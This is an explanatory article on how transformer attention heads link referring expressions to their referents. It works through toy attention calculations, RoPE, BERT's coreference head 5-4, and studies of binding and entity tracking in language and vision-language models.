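# Attention heads that link referring expressions to the objects they describe

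## How an attention head links a description to an object

A referring expression is a phrase that picks out one particular thing, called its referent. In a story, the phrase "the mug on the left" points back to earlier words: "On the left of the shelf stood a blue mug, and on the right a green mug. Anna took the mug on the left." In a question about a photograph of the same shelf, it points to a region of the picture. The referent is the blue mug in both cases, but only the story has an antecedent, an earlier phrase that names the same thing ("a blue mug").

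Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer that processes either version has to connect the phrase to the right mug. Its attention heads, small units that move information from one part of the input to another, do much of this. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, uses the same heads for both because it turns the image into extra items in the same sequence as the words.

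### Queries, keys and values

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Only attention heads let one token's vector affect another's, so the model must use at least one attention head to connect "the mug on the left" to the blue mug.

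Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, and the results are a query, a key and a value. A filing cabinet is a fair picture of it: the query is the search term, the key is the label on a drawer, and the value is what the drawer holds. The difference is that a head never opens just one drawer. It opens all of them by different amounts, and the attention weights are those amounts. For query token $i$, the weight on token $j$ is

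$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of query and key (their entries multiplied pair by pair and added up), and $d$ is the number of entries in each. Taking exponentials makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights add up to 1. Together, these two steps are called the softmax function. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The dot products are divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors make them so large that the softmax gives weights very close to 0 or 1, where the model can hardly learn.

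Take a head with $d = 4$ and stop at the word "mug" in Anna's sentence. Suppose that its query there is (2, 1, 1, 0), and compare it with just four earlier tokens. (These are invented numbers. A head in a real model might have 128 entries, and nobody picks them by hand.)

| Earlier token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mug" (blue) | (2, 1, 1, 3) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.46 |
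| "mug" (green) | (2, 1, 1, −3) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.46 |
| "shelf" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| "Anna" | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

The head picks out the mugs but splits its attention evenly between them. In this toy example, the fourth entry of a key stands for left or right, and the query for "mug" has a zero there. Three words later, at "left", we take the query to be (2, 1, 1, 1). The blue mug's score rises from 3 to 4.5, and the green mug's falls to 1.5. After the softmax, the blue mug has a weight of 0.92 and the green mug 0.05.

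A layer runs many such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can match nouns while another follows word order. The base version of BERT, a text model from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model used in several recent studies, has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in all. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, write L14 H24 for head 24 of layer 14. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, use a shorter form, writing 5-4 for L5 H4.

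### Which tokens a token can attend to

The query for "mug" contains a deliberate zero because "on the left" comes after "mug", and in most language models a token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those tokens get no weight. Vaswani and colleagues put the mask in the part of their network that writes text, since a model that is learning to predict the next word must not have access to that word.

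BERT has no causal mask. It is trained partly to fill in blanks in finished text, so its tokens attend in both directions. Clark and colleagues found five heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the next token, which a causal mask would rule out. The vector for "mug" can therefore include information from "on the left", even though that phrase comes after it.

With a causal mask, only the last token of a description can attend to all of it. Kang and colleagues therefore use the query of the last text token to represent the whole description, even when that token is a full stop. This is a sensible assumption, but a given head may link the description to the object at a different token. Other researchers use the attention from every token of the question, or from the tokens of the answer as the model generates them. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery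 Scores Actually Find?*, compared these options and found that the choice strongly affects which heads a search identifies.

### From a picture to a sequence

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each. The projector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. Each patch gets one token, though some models merge a few neighbouring patches into one. In the arrangement that Kang and colleagues describe, the model flattens the grid of tokens into a single line, puts it before the text, and runs the language model on the whole sequence.

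The usual way to flatten the grid is raster order, which goes left to right along each row, from the top row to the bottom. If the grid is $P$ patches wide, and rows, columns and positions are numbered from zero, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ is at position $rP + c$. With $P = 24$, two patches side by side in a row are neighbours in the sequence, while a patch and the one directly below it are 24 positions apart. The last patch of a row comes just before the first patch of the next row, although the two are at opposite edges of the picture.

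The image tokens come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to it inside the language model. Their vectors are the same whether the question is about the mug or the kettle. Any link between the words and a region has to come from later tokens that attend back to the image.

Researchers can also arrange one query token's weights on the image tokens back into the image grid to make an attention map, a picture of where the head attends. For "the mug on the left", a head that links the phrase to its object should show a bright spot over the blue mug.

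The usual measure of how well a region matches the blue mug is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the mug is 10 units by 10, and the model's box is the same size but 3 units too far to the right. The boxes share 70 square units and together cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54. If the model's box is one more unit to the right, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.5 as the typical threshold for a correct answer, so only the first box would count as correct. Kang and colleagues apply IoU directly to attention maps by comparing the region formed by patches with above-average weight to the object's true outline.

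### How position enters the score

The softmax formula doesn't depend on word order. If the earlier tokens are shuffled but their vectors stay the same, their dot products with the query also stay the same. Word order matters in a phrase like "the mug on the left", so a transformer needs an extra signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector, and BERT adds a learned vector for each position. Most recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as now a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D.

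RoPE rotates the query and the key by an angle that grows with position. For vectors with two entries, the query at position $m$ becomes

$$R(m\theta)\,q = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} q_1 \\ q_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. By the same rule the key at position $n$ becomes $R(n\theta)\,k$. Their dot product is then

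$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R(m\theta)^\top R(n\theta)\,k = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k$$

The last step works because transposing a rotation reverses it. Turning forward by $n\theta$ and back by $m\theta$ is the same as turning once by $(n-m)\theta$, which depends only on the difference between the two positions. Geometrically, a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. If both tokens move 1,000 places down the text, both vectors turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change.

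Suppose $q$ and $k$ have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation, and $\theta$ is 0.1 radians. The score is $\cos 0.5$, about 0.88, at positions 12 and 7 and also at positions 1,012 and 1,007, because both pairs are 5 positions apart. At a distance of 30, the same two vectors have a score of $\cos 3$, about −0.99.

Real heads have more than two entries, so RoPE groups them in pairs and gives each pair its own angle, $\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$ in the version of Su and colleagues. With $d = 128$, the first pair completes a full rotation after about six tokens and the last after about 54,000. Different entries therefore respond to distance on different scales, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. Su and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the score that tends to shrink as the distance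 grows, which fits the intuition that words far apart are less related. Because this is only an upper bound, a head can still attend to something far back if the match is good enough.

Plain RoPE is a bit awkward for images. With patches in raster order, the distance between the word "left" and a patch is the number of positions between them in the sequence, so the bottom row of the photograph is closer to the text than the top row. One response is to use position encodings made for images, which give each patch a row and a column.

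### Reading, masking and redirecting

Even if a head's attention map highlights the blue mug whenever the question is about that mug, the model may not use the head to answer. Researchers investigate this in three ways, which don't all test the same thing.

Reading the attention weights is the method that takes the least compute. A single run of the model gives the weights of every head, so it is easy to rank a thousand heads by how strongly they attend to the described object. But this only shows that where a head attends correlates with what the description refers to. The head might not use any of the information it reads from that object.

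A head can give a token a high weight and still take little from it, because the head's output is a sum of weights times values, and a value can be tiny. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. High weights with little effect are common in BERT. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which BERT's input format puts after each text, yet their gradient measure suggested that attending more or less to it would barely change the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) explains this by showing that, for this token, high weights tend to go with short value vectors (after the head's output matrix), with a rank correlation of −0.69,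 so the two largely cancel. Both groups think a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to do, because this has little effect on the output. A token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink, and attention sinks also occur in images.

Even when the value is large, the attention weight shows only where information comes from, a limit that Park and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. By the middle layers, an image token's vector already contains information from other patches, so a token on the mug may carry information about more than the mug, and other tokens may carry information about the mug. *Where To Look?* (2026), which traces how image tokens affect the answer, reports that tokens with strong effects did not consistently lie on the object in question.

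Earlier work disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction, and concluded that attention weights mostly don't explain what a model does. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights inside trained text classifiers and found that attention predicts which inputs matter, but noisily. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and showed that the alternative patterns did badly on a diagnostic test they had designed. Their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than transformers. For transformers, Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, defend a filtered version of attention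 weights that keeps only their effective part. Attention maps still have some value, but a claim about what the model uses needs an experiment on the heads themselves.

The obvious way to test a head is to mask it. This can mean setting its whole output to zero, as in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025). It can also mean cutting only some of its links by setting their scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. This second method is called attention knockout, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the remaining weights scale up so that they still add to 1. In the toy example, cutting the link from "left" to the blue mug leaves the head with a weight of 0.55 on the green mug, 0.33 on the shelf and 0.12 on Anna. The head now passes on mostly information about the wrong mug, which could do more damage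 than passing on nothing about either mug. Kadir and Sonntag cut a head's links to all image tokens at once, which avoids this problem.

If accuracy falls after masking, the model needed those heads for something. But removing any part of a network can do harm, so the fair comparison is with masking an equal number of random heads, preferably from the same layers. Losing one specific ability is also more informative than a general drop in performance. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), cutting attention from the tokens after the image to the object's tokens made models much worse at locating the object, but they still classified it about as well as before.

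If accuracy doesn't fall, the heads may be useless, or other heads may have compensated for them. To get around this ambiguity, some studies use activation patching. They copy a head's activity from a run where the object is present into a run where it is absent, and check whether this restores the right answer.

Redirecting keeps the head in place and changes where it attends. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, add a large positive number to the scores of the image tokens in a chosen region and a large negative one to the scores of the other image tokens, before the softmax. In the toy example, adding 5 to the green mug's score at "left" and subtracting 5 from the blue mug's raises the green mug's weight from 0.05 to 0.99. If the model now answers as if the question were about the green mug, then where the heads attend affects the answer, which neither reading nor masking could have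 shown. However, the combined weight of "shelf" and "Anna" also falls, from 0.04 to under 0.01, even though their scores did not change. A large push towards one region reduces the weight on everything else the head attended to, so a redirected head may be in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

Every other head still attends to the whole image. Heads that change the answer when a researcher redirects them may also contribute little to it when nobody intervenes. Random heads again serve as the control, but the results conflict. Gandikota and Bau report that redirecting random heads does not change the answer. Kadir and Sonntag intervened just as strongly on the same model, with a different test, and none of the head sets they had selected by attention steered the answer better than random sets from the same layers. They treat masking and redirecting as tests of independent properties.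 Some heads can steer an answer that the model would ordinarily reach without them, and some heads that the model does need may have so many backups that redirecting them alone changes nothing.

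## The coreference head in BERT

In 2019, BERT was one of the strongest text models available, and researchers had only begun to study what its attention heads did. Clark and colleagues examined all 144 heads and found that one, head 5-4, often attends from a phrase to its antecedent. Better models have since replaced BERT, but later work on attention heads and reference still cites this result.

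BERT was trained to fill in blanks in text and to judge whether one passage followed another. It was not trained on coreference, the task of working out which phrases refer to the same thing. If one of its heads links "the potter" to an earlier "ceramicist", the head learned this as a by-product of that training.

### Treating a head as a classifier

Clark and colleagues' method needs no extra training. They run BERT on a text and, for each head, take the other word that a given word attends to most as the head's prediction. They can then measure each head's accuracy, as with any other classifier.

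The first tests were on grammar, and several heads turned out to specialize in particular grammatical relations. Head 8-11 links a word like "the" to its noun with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word. Head 8-10 links a direct object to its verb with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word at the best fixed distance. But no head is good at grammar in general. The best one finds the right link for 34.5% of words, not far ahead of always choosing the next word (26.3%).

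Take the sentence "The ceramicist wrapped a mug, and Anna paid the craftswoman", where the craftswoman is the ceramicist. BERT has a fixed vocabulary and breaks rarer words into pieces, which affected about 8% of the words in the grammar data. Suppose that "ceramicist" becomes "ceramic" and "ist", and that "craftswoman" becomes "crafts" and "woman". The head then has two sets of weights for "craftswoman", one for each piece. (These weights are invented.)

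| Attention from | "ceramic" | "ist" | "mug" | "Anna" | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crafts" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| "woman" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Clark and colleagues convert weights between word pieces into weights between words by adding up the weights to a word's pieces and averaging the weights from them. The merged weights from each word still add up to 1. The weight from "crafts" to "ceramicist" is 0.30 in total and the weight from "woman" is 0.60, so the weight from "craftswoman" to "ceramicist" is 0.45. The weight to "Anna" is the average of 0.35 and 0.15, which is 0.25. If no other word has more than 0.45, the head's answer is "ceramicist", which is correct. Without the merging, its answer for "crafts" would have been "Anna".

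### The coreference test

For coreference, Clark and colleagues used CoNLL-2012, a dataset of texts in which annotators have marked the phrases that refer to the same thing. They compared phrases by their main words, such as "mug" in "the blue mug". (Linguists call this the head word, a term unrelated to attention heads.) Their measure, antecedent selection accuracy, is the percentage of phrases whose main word attends most to the main word of an antecedent.

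This test is easier than full coreference resolution in two ways. Every phrase in it has an antecedent, so the head never has to recognise that a phrase introduces something new. Each document is also cut to 128 tokens to save memory, which removes all the long-distance links.

They compared the heads with three simple methods, and all three fail on the ceramicist:

- The nearest-mention method picks the closest other phrase that refers to something, which here is "Anna".
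- The word-matching method picks the closest phrase with the same main word. No other phrase has "craftswoman" as its main word, so it finds nothing.
- The rule-based system tries four rules in order and takes the closest phrase that satisfies the earliest one. It looks for an identical phrase, then the same main word, then a match in number, gender and person, and finally any other phrase. The first two rules find nothing, and the third picks Anna, who is a woman and the closest match.

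The best head was 5-4. Its accuracy, in per cent, compares with the three methods as follows:

| Method | All | Pronouns | Proper names | Nominal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

A dedicated neural system from 2015 scored 83%, but it was tested on full documents and with a different way of finding the phrases, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

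Nominal phrases are built around a common noun, like "the craftswoman" or "the mug on the left". They matter most here because they are descriptions. A writer who mentions Anna again will often repeat her name, and a method that looks for the same word will find it. A description is more likely to use new words, so a head needs some information about what the words mean. Head 5-4 beats word matching by 18 points on nominal phrases but by only 6 on proper names.

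Some of the 58% will be easy cases, where the same noun appears twice. But word matching gets only 40% of nominal phrases right, so at least 18 of the 58 points come from the 60% where it fails. Head 5-4 therefore finds the antecedent for at least 30% of those phrases (18 out of 60). Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can loosely match synonyms.

When there are two mugs, both match the noun in "the mug on the left", and only "on the left" separates them. The scores don't measure how well head 5-4 does when two candidates share a noun, so it may handle synonyms well but still be poor at telling such candidates apart.

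Training may account for only part of the 65%. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, ran nearly the same test on several models, including one with random weights, whose best head scored 50%. That is high for an untrained network, and it makes the nearest-mention method, at 27%, seem a weak baseline.

The untrained head got 47% on pronouns, 60% on names and 41% on nominal phrases, which is close to word matching (47%, 67% and 40%). This is probably because copies of the same word start out with similar vectors, and among so many random heads a few will happen to match similar vectors. On this version of the test, the best head in BERT scored 70% overall, 76% on names and 64% on nominal phrases, so training adds 23 points on nominal phrases but only 16 on names.

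*Open Sesame* (2019) reports a weaker result for reflexive pronouns such as "herself". BERT's attention tends to favour the right noun phrase even when there are distractors, but the preference is less clear-cut than the grammatical rule.

### Links by association

Some descriptions depend on an earlier phrase without naming the same thing, a link that linguists call bridging. In "Anna reached the house, but the door was locked", the door belongs to that house. Neither word matching nor a list of synonyms helps identify this link, since a door isn't a kind of house.

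Pandit and Hou (2021), in *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models*, looked for heads in BERT that carry these links. In one of their 622 annotated examples, "the economy" means the economy of Poland, which the sentence mentions earlier. For each head, they measured what share of its attention the main word of the later phrase gives to the main word of the earlier one. They also measured attention in the other direction, which is possible because BERT has no causal mask.

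The higher layers had the strongest links. Heads 5-1, 9-12, 11-3, and heads 2 to 4 of layer 12 stood out consistently. Head 5-4 was not among them, which suggests that BERT uses different heads for "the same thing" and "something that belongs to it".

The overall signal weakened as the two phrases got farther apart. Pandit and Hou grouped the examples by this distance, from the same sentence to 6–10 sentences apart, and gave BERT all the text in between. The lower layers lost the link as the distance grew, while the prominent heads held up fairly well. Part of the drop may be because attention is spread over more words in a longer text. Their measure corrects for length, but it may not remove the whole effect.

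The prominent heads also do better when the two words are closely related in any text. They do well on pairs like "house" and "basement" or "disease" and "infection", but badly on pairs like "OPEC" and a production-sharing "pool", where a reader has to follow the passage to see the connection. The heads may simply be responding to related words, which would often give the right answer without any inference.

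Pandit and Hou don't give an accuracy for single heads, so none of their figures can be compared directly with head 5-4's 65%. They tested whole models by asking them to fill in phrases like "the economy of ___". The best version found the right antecedent in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for the best dedicated system at the time. Bridging is evidently much harder for these models than coreference.

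### Does the model need the head?

The main objection to these results is that BERT may not need the heads. Clark and colleagues didn't test this by masking head 5-4. They reply that they were studying what BERT had learned, and that a head which has learned a relation is interesting even if the model doesn't always use it. This is reasonable, but it means they can't claim to show how BERT interprets a description.

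The experiment by Deshpande and Narasimhan makes the objection much stronger. Other researchers had noticed that many trained heads follow simple patterns, such as attending to the next token whatever the text says. Deshpande and Narasimhan wondered whether a model would learn faster if they imposed such patterns from the start. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with an added penalty:

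$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{blanks}} + \alpha_t \sum_{\text{guided heads}} \lVert H - P \rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for filling in blanks. In the second, $H$ is the table of a head's attention weights and $P$ is the pattern the head should follow, for example a 1 for the next token and a 0 everywhere else. The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks to zero during training. In each layer they guided one head towards the next token, one towards the previous token, and the other guided heads towards the first token of the text. They then looked for the best coreference head in each model.

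| Model | Loss on new text | CoNLL-2012, all phrases | CoNLL-2012, nominal phrases | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0 | 50% | 41% | 27% |
| Ordinary training | 2.47 | 68% | 58% | 87% |
| Half of the heads guided | 2.29 | 28% | 21% | 84% |
| All heads guided | 2.31 | 21% | 13% | 0% |

Both guided models had a lower loss than the ordinary one, meaning they were better at filling in blanks. Yet their best coreference heads did worse on CoNLL-2012 than those of a model with random weights. Guided models did about as well as ordinary ones, or slightly better, on most of the English tasks that Deshpande and Narasimhan tried, which covered inference, question answering and spotting duplicate questions.

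So a model can be good at predicting words without a head like 5-4. This doesn't show that the model can do without coreference, because the loss is an average over all the blanks, and few of them depend on knowing what a phrase refers to. Deshpande and Narasimhan didn't test whether the guided models could still work out who "her" was. These models may also have spread coreference over several heads, which a search for the single best head would miss.

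The half-guided model's best head scored only 28% on real text but 84% on synthetic sentences like "The CEO led her company to success", each with a distracting sentence added. Deshpande and Narasimhan explain the low scores by saying that the fixed pattern of guided heads keeps them from attending to the antecedent. This explanation works much better for the fully guided model, which scored zero on the synthetic sentences. Half of the heads in the half-guided model were not held to a fixed pattern, and at least one of them clearly attended to the antecedent in the synthetic sentences.

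There is some evidence on the other side. Clark and colleagues cite work by Elena Voita and others on translation models, which found that most heads could be removed without much harm, and that the important heads that remained tended to have a recognisable function. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that heads for grammatical relations appear suddenly while models like BERT are training, and that they are crucial to the linguistic abilities that develop afterwards. That finding is about grammar, though, and may not hold for coreference heads.

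Changing where a head attends is a more direct test. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, did this with translation, where the right pronoun often depends on the antecedent. If a German translation uses the feminine "die Tasse" for "the mug", a later "it" that refers to the mug has to become "sie". Their models had to choose between translations that differed only in a pronoun. For each head, they set the attention weight from the pronoun to the antecedent to 0.01 or 0.99 and measured the accuracy again.

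Many heads that attended to the antecedent made no difference. In NLLB-200, a multilingual model, one head in the part that processes the English text clearly linked pronouns to antecedents when the model translated into German, but changing its attention had no effect. The same was true of at least four heads for French. But in a smaller model, OPUS-MT, nearly eliminating one head's attention to the antecedent in the German text lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and forcing the head to attend there raised it by more than 5.

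### Coreference heads in decoder models

Two studies from 2026 looked at heads of this kind in decoders, the models that write text behind a causal mask.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, gave Qwen3-1.7B unfinished sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or "her". They then changed "sister" to "bike", which makes "them" a poor choice, and copied the activity of individual heads from the bike sentence into the sister sentence to see which heads' activity made "them" less likely.

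The head most like 5-4 is L13 H6. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John", and when the sentence continues with "them", it attends to all of "Mary and her sister". Dang and colleagues consider it the same kind of head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT. It accounts for about 25% of the difference in probability that they measured, although they don't think it is directly involved in choosing the pronoun.

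The choice between "them" and "her" depends most on two later heads, L23 H12 and L23 H13. From the word "at", just before the pronoun, these heads attend to both Mary and the sister when "them" is likely, and to Mary when "her" is likely. The more they attend to the sister relative to Mary, the more likely "them" is, with a correlation of almost 0.8 for each head.

Dang and colleagues found similar heads in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT2-medium. But all their sentences come from templates, so "her" always refers to the name just before it. A head that just attends a couple of words back would show the same attention pattern at "her". They don't report how often L13 H6 finds the right antecedent in ordinary text.

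In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how a model chooses a pronoun when a text mentions two people. For example, a text introduces a technician as "he" and then a customer as "she", and the model has to complete "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The researchers searched six decoders for heads that carry the technician's pronoun to the blank, then set those heads' outputs to zero on new examples.

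| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

For the OLMo models and Qwen, this is good evidence that a few heads matter, because removing the same number of random heads has little effect. In Llama, the drop was no larger than with random heads. Trinley and colleagues suspect that coreference in Llama is spread over many heads, which would make a coreference head hard to find. Each figure comes from only 50 examples, so the small drop in Gemma could be partly noise.

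Trinley and colleagues picked heads by their effect on the pronoun the model is about to write, whereas Clark and colleagues were looking for heads like 5-4, which attends from a phrase already in the text to its antecedent. A model could use different heads for the two jobs, as Qwen3-1.7B seems to do.

No one appears to have repeated the CoNLL-2012 test on a decoder. The test measures attention from the main word of a phrase, such as "mug" in "the mug on the left". A decoder can't use later words when it processes "mug", so a fair test would measure attention from the end of the phrase.

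## How language models find an entity from what was said about it

In the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie. Who loves jam?", the question describes a person by a property, and the model has to return the name. Similar word meanings, such as those of "ceramicist" and "craftswoman", give head 5-4 in BERT some help, but the meaning of "jam" is unrelated to Joe. The two are linked only because this text puts them in the same clause, and keeping track of such links is called binding.

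The causal mask makes the task harder. A decoder's vector for "Joe" can't contain the information that Joe loves jam, because "jam" comes later in the text. A head at the end of the question therefore can't just search for a name marked "loves jam", so the model needs another way to connect the two words.

### Tags that don't depend on content

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model attaches the same tag, which they call a binding ID, to both words. Ann and ale get tag 0, Joe and jam get tag 1, and Pete and pie get tag 2. The tags don't depend on what the words mean. If the second clause were "Sue loves soup", Sue and soup would get tag 1. To answer the question, the model finds the tag on "jam" and returns the name with the same tag.

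Their more specific claim is that a tag is a vector, which the model simply adds to the vector for the word's content:

$$Z_{\text{Joe}} = f_{\text{name}}(\text{Joe}) + b_{\text{name}}(1), \qquad Z_{\text{jam}} = f_{\text{food}}(\text{jam}) + b_{\text{food}}(1)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the model's vectors at a word, $f$ for the content and $b$ for the tag. Names and foods have their own versions of each tag, so "the same tag" means the same number, not an identical vector.

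If this is right, swapping the tags without changing the words should be possible. $b$ can't be read off directly, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate by averaging the vectors of the second food over many texts and subtracting the same average for the first food. The foods themselves cancel out, which leaves $b_{\text{food}}(1) - b_{\text{food}}(0)$. Adding this difference to "ale" and subtracting it from "jam" should swap their tags.

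Feng and Steinhardt tried this on LLaMA-30B. Each text said that two people live in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ended with a question about which city one of them lives in. The table shows what each swap would do to the first two clauses of the running example, and how often LLaMA still gave the original answer about the first person and about the second in the capitals task.

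| Swap | Ann | ale | Joe | jam | Predicted answer to "Who loves jam?" | Measured accuracy (capitals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Joe | 0.99 and 1.00 |
| Tags of the foods | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ann | 0.00 and 0.03 |
| Tags of the names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Ann | 0.00 and 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Joe | 0.97 and 0.99 |

A model guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gives the other person's answer, as the tag explanation predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the added vector's direction matters, not just its length.

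Unlike the capitals task, which gives a name and asks for a place, "Who loves jam?" asks for a name. Feng and Steinhardt also tested questions of this kind, using three-part facts such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". When the question gave the hobby and asked for the name, swapping tags lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.03 or less.

The tags also carry over from one kind of text to another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.87 with tags from texts that list all the people before all the places and 0.71 with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with the task's own tags and 0.31 with random vectors. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, Pythia and LLaMA. But in a multiple-choice task, the model Tulu-13B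 seemed to store each answer's letter directly with its text instead of linking the two with a tag.

A tag could just be a position in the list, as the numbering 0, 1 and 2 suggests. Feng and Steinhardt report that binding doesn't depend on position, but their test only rules out that the model relies on token positions when it answers. They changed the angles that RoPE applies, so that the vectors of the two names appeared to be at each other's positions, and the model still paired each name with the place originally given for it. The vectors kept the tags they had received earlier, and those tags could come from counting the clauses.

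*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes tags of this sort, called ordering IDs, which mark whether something is the first or second of its type. A name can get its tag before the model reaches the rest of the clause, so the causal mask doesn't prevent the tagging. In the paper's account, one copy of the tag sits at "Joe", where it shapes the key, and another reaches the last token, where it shapes the query. When the two match, the head attends to "Joe" and retrieves its content through the value.

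### The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B

Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare the tags. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, searched for these heads. They gave Llama-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". As in the running example, the final phrase repeats the second item of a clause (the box, or jam) and the model has to return the first (the apple, or Joe).

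To find the heads, they used path patching. They ran the model on a text and then replaced a head's activity with its activity from a scrambled text, but only along one route, for example from that head straight to the output. The score for the route is the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. Prakash and colleagues kept the routes with the most negative scores. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that fed into the heads they had just found. This gave 90 heads. They dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the result, which left 72.

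Here are the four groups in the order in which information passes through them, with the tokens translated into the running example:

| Group | Heads | Active at | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | "jam" in the list | the other words of its clause |
| Position detectors | 20 | "jam" in the question | "jam" in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | the last token | "jam" in the question |
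| Value fetchers | 40 | the last token | "Joe" |

The position detectors find where the queried item is in the list, and the position transmitters pass that position to the last token. This changes the queries of the value fetchers there, so that they attend to the right name and copy it to the output. L21 H3 is a prominent value fetcher. The layers fit this order, with the detectors in layers 1 to 13, the transmitters in layers 11 to 19 and the fetchers in layers 14 to 29. Prakash and colleagues count a head once for each token at which it matters, so their 72 entries cover 67 different heads. L11 H23, for example, is in three of the groups.

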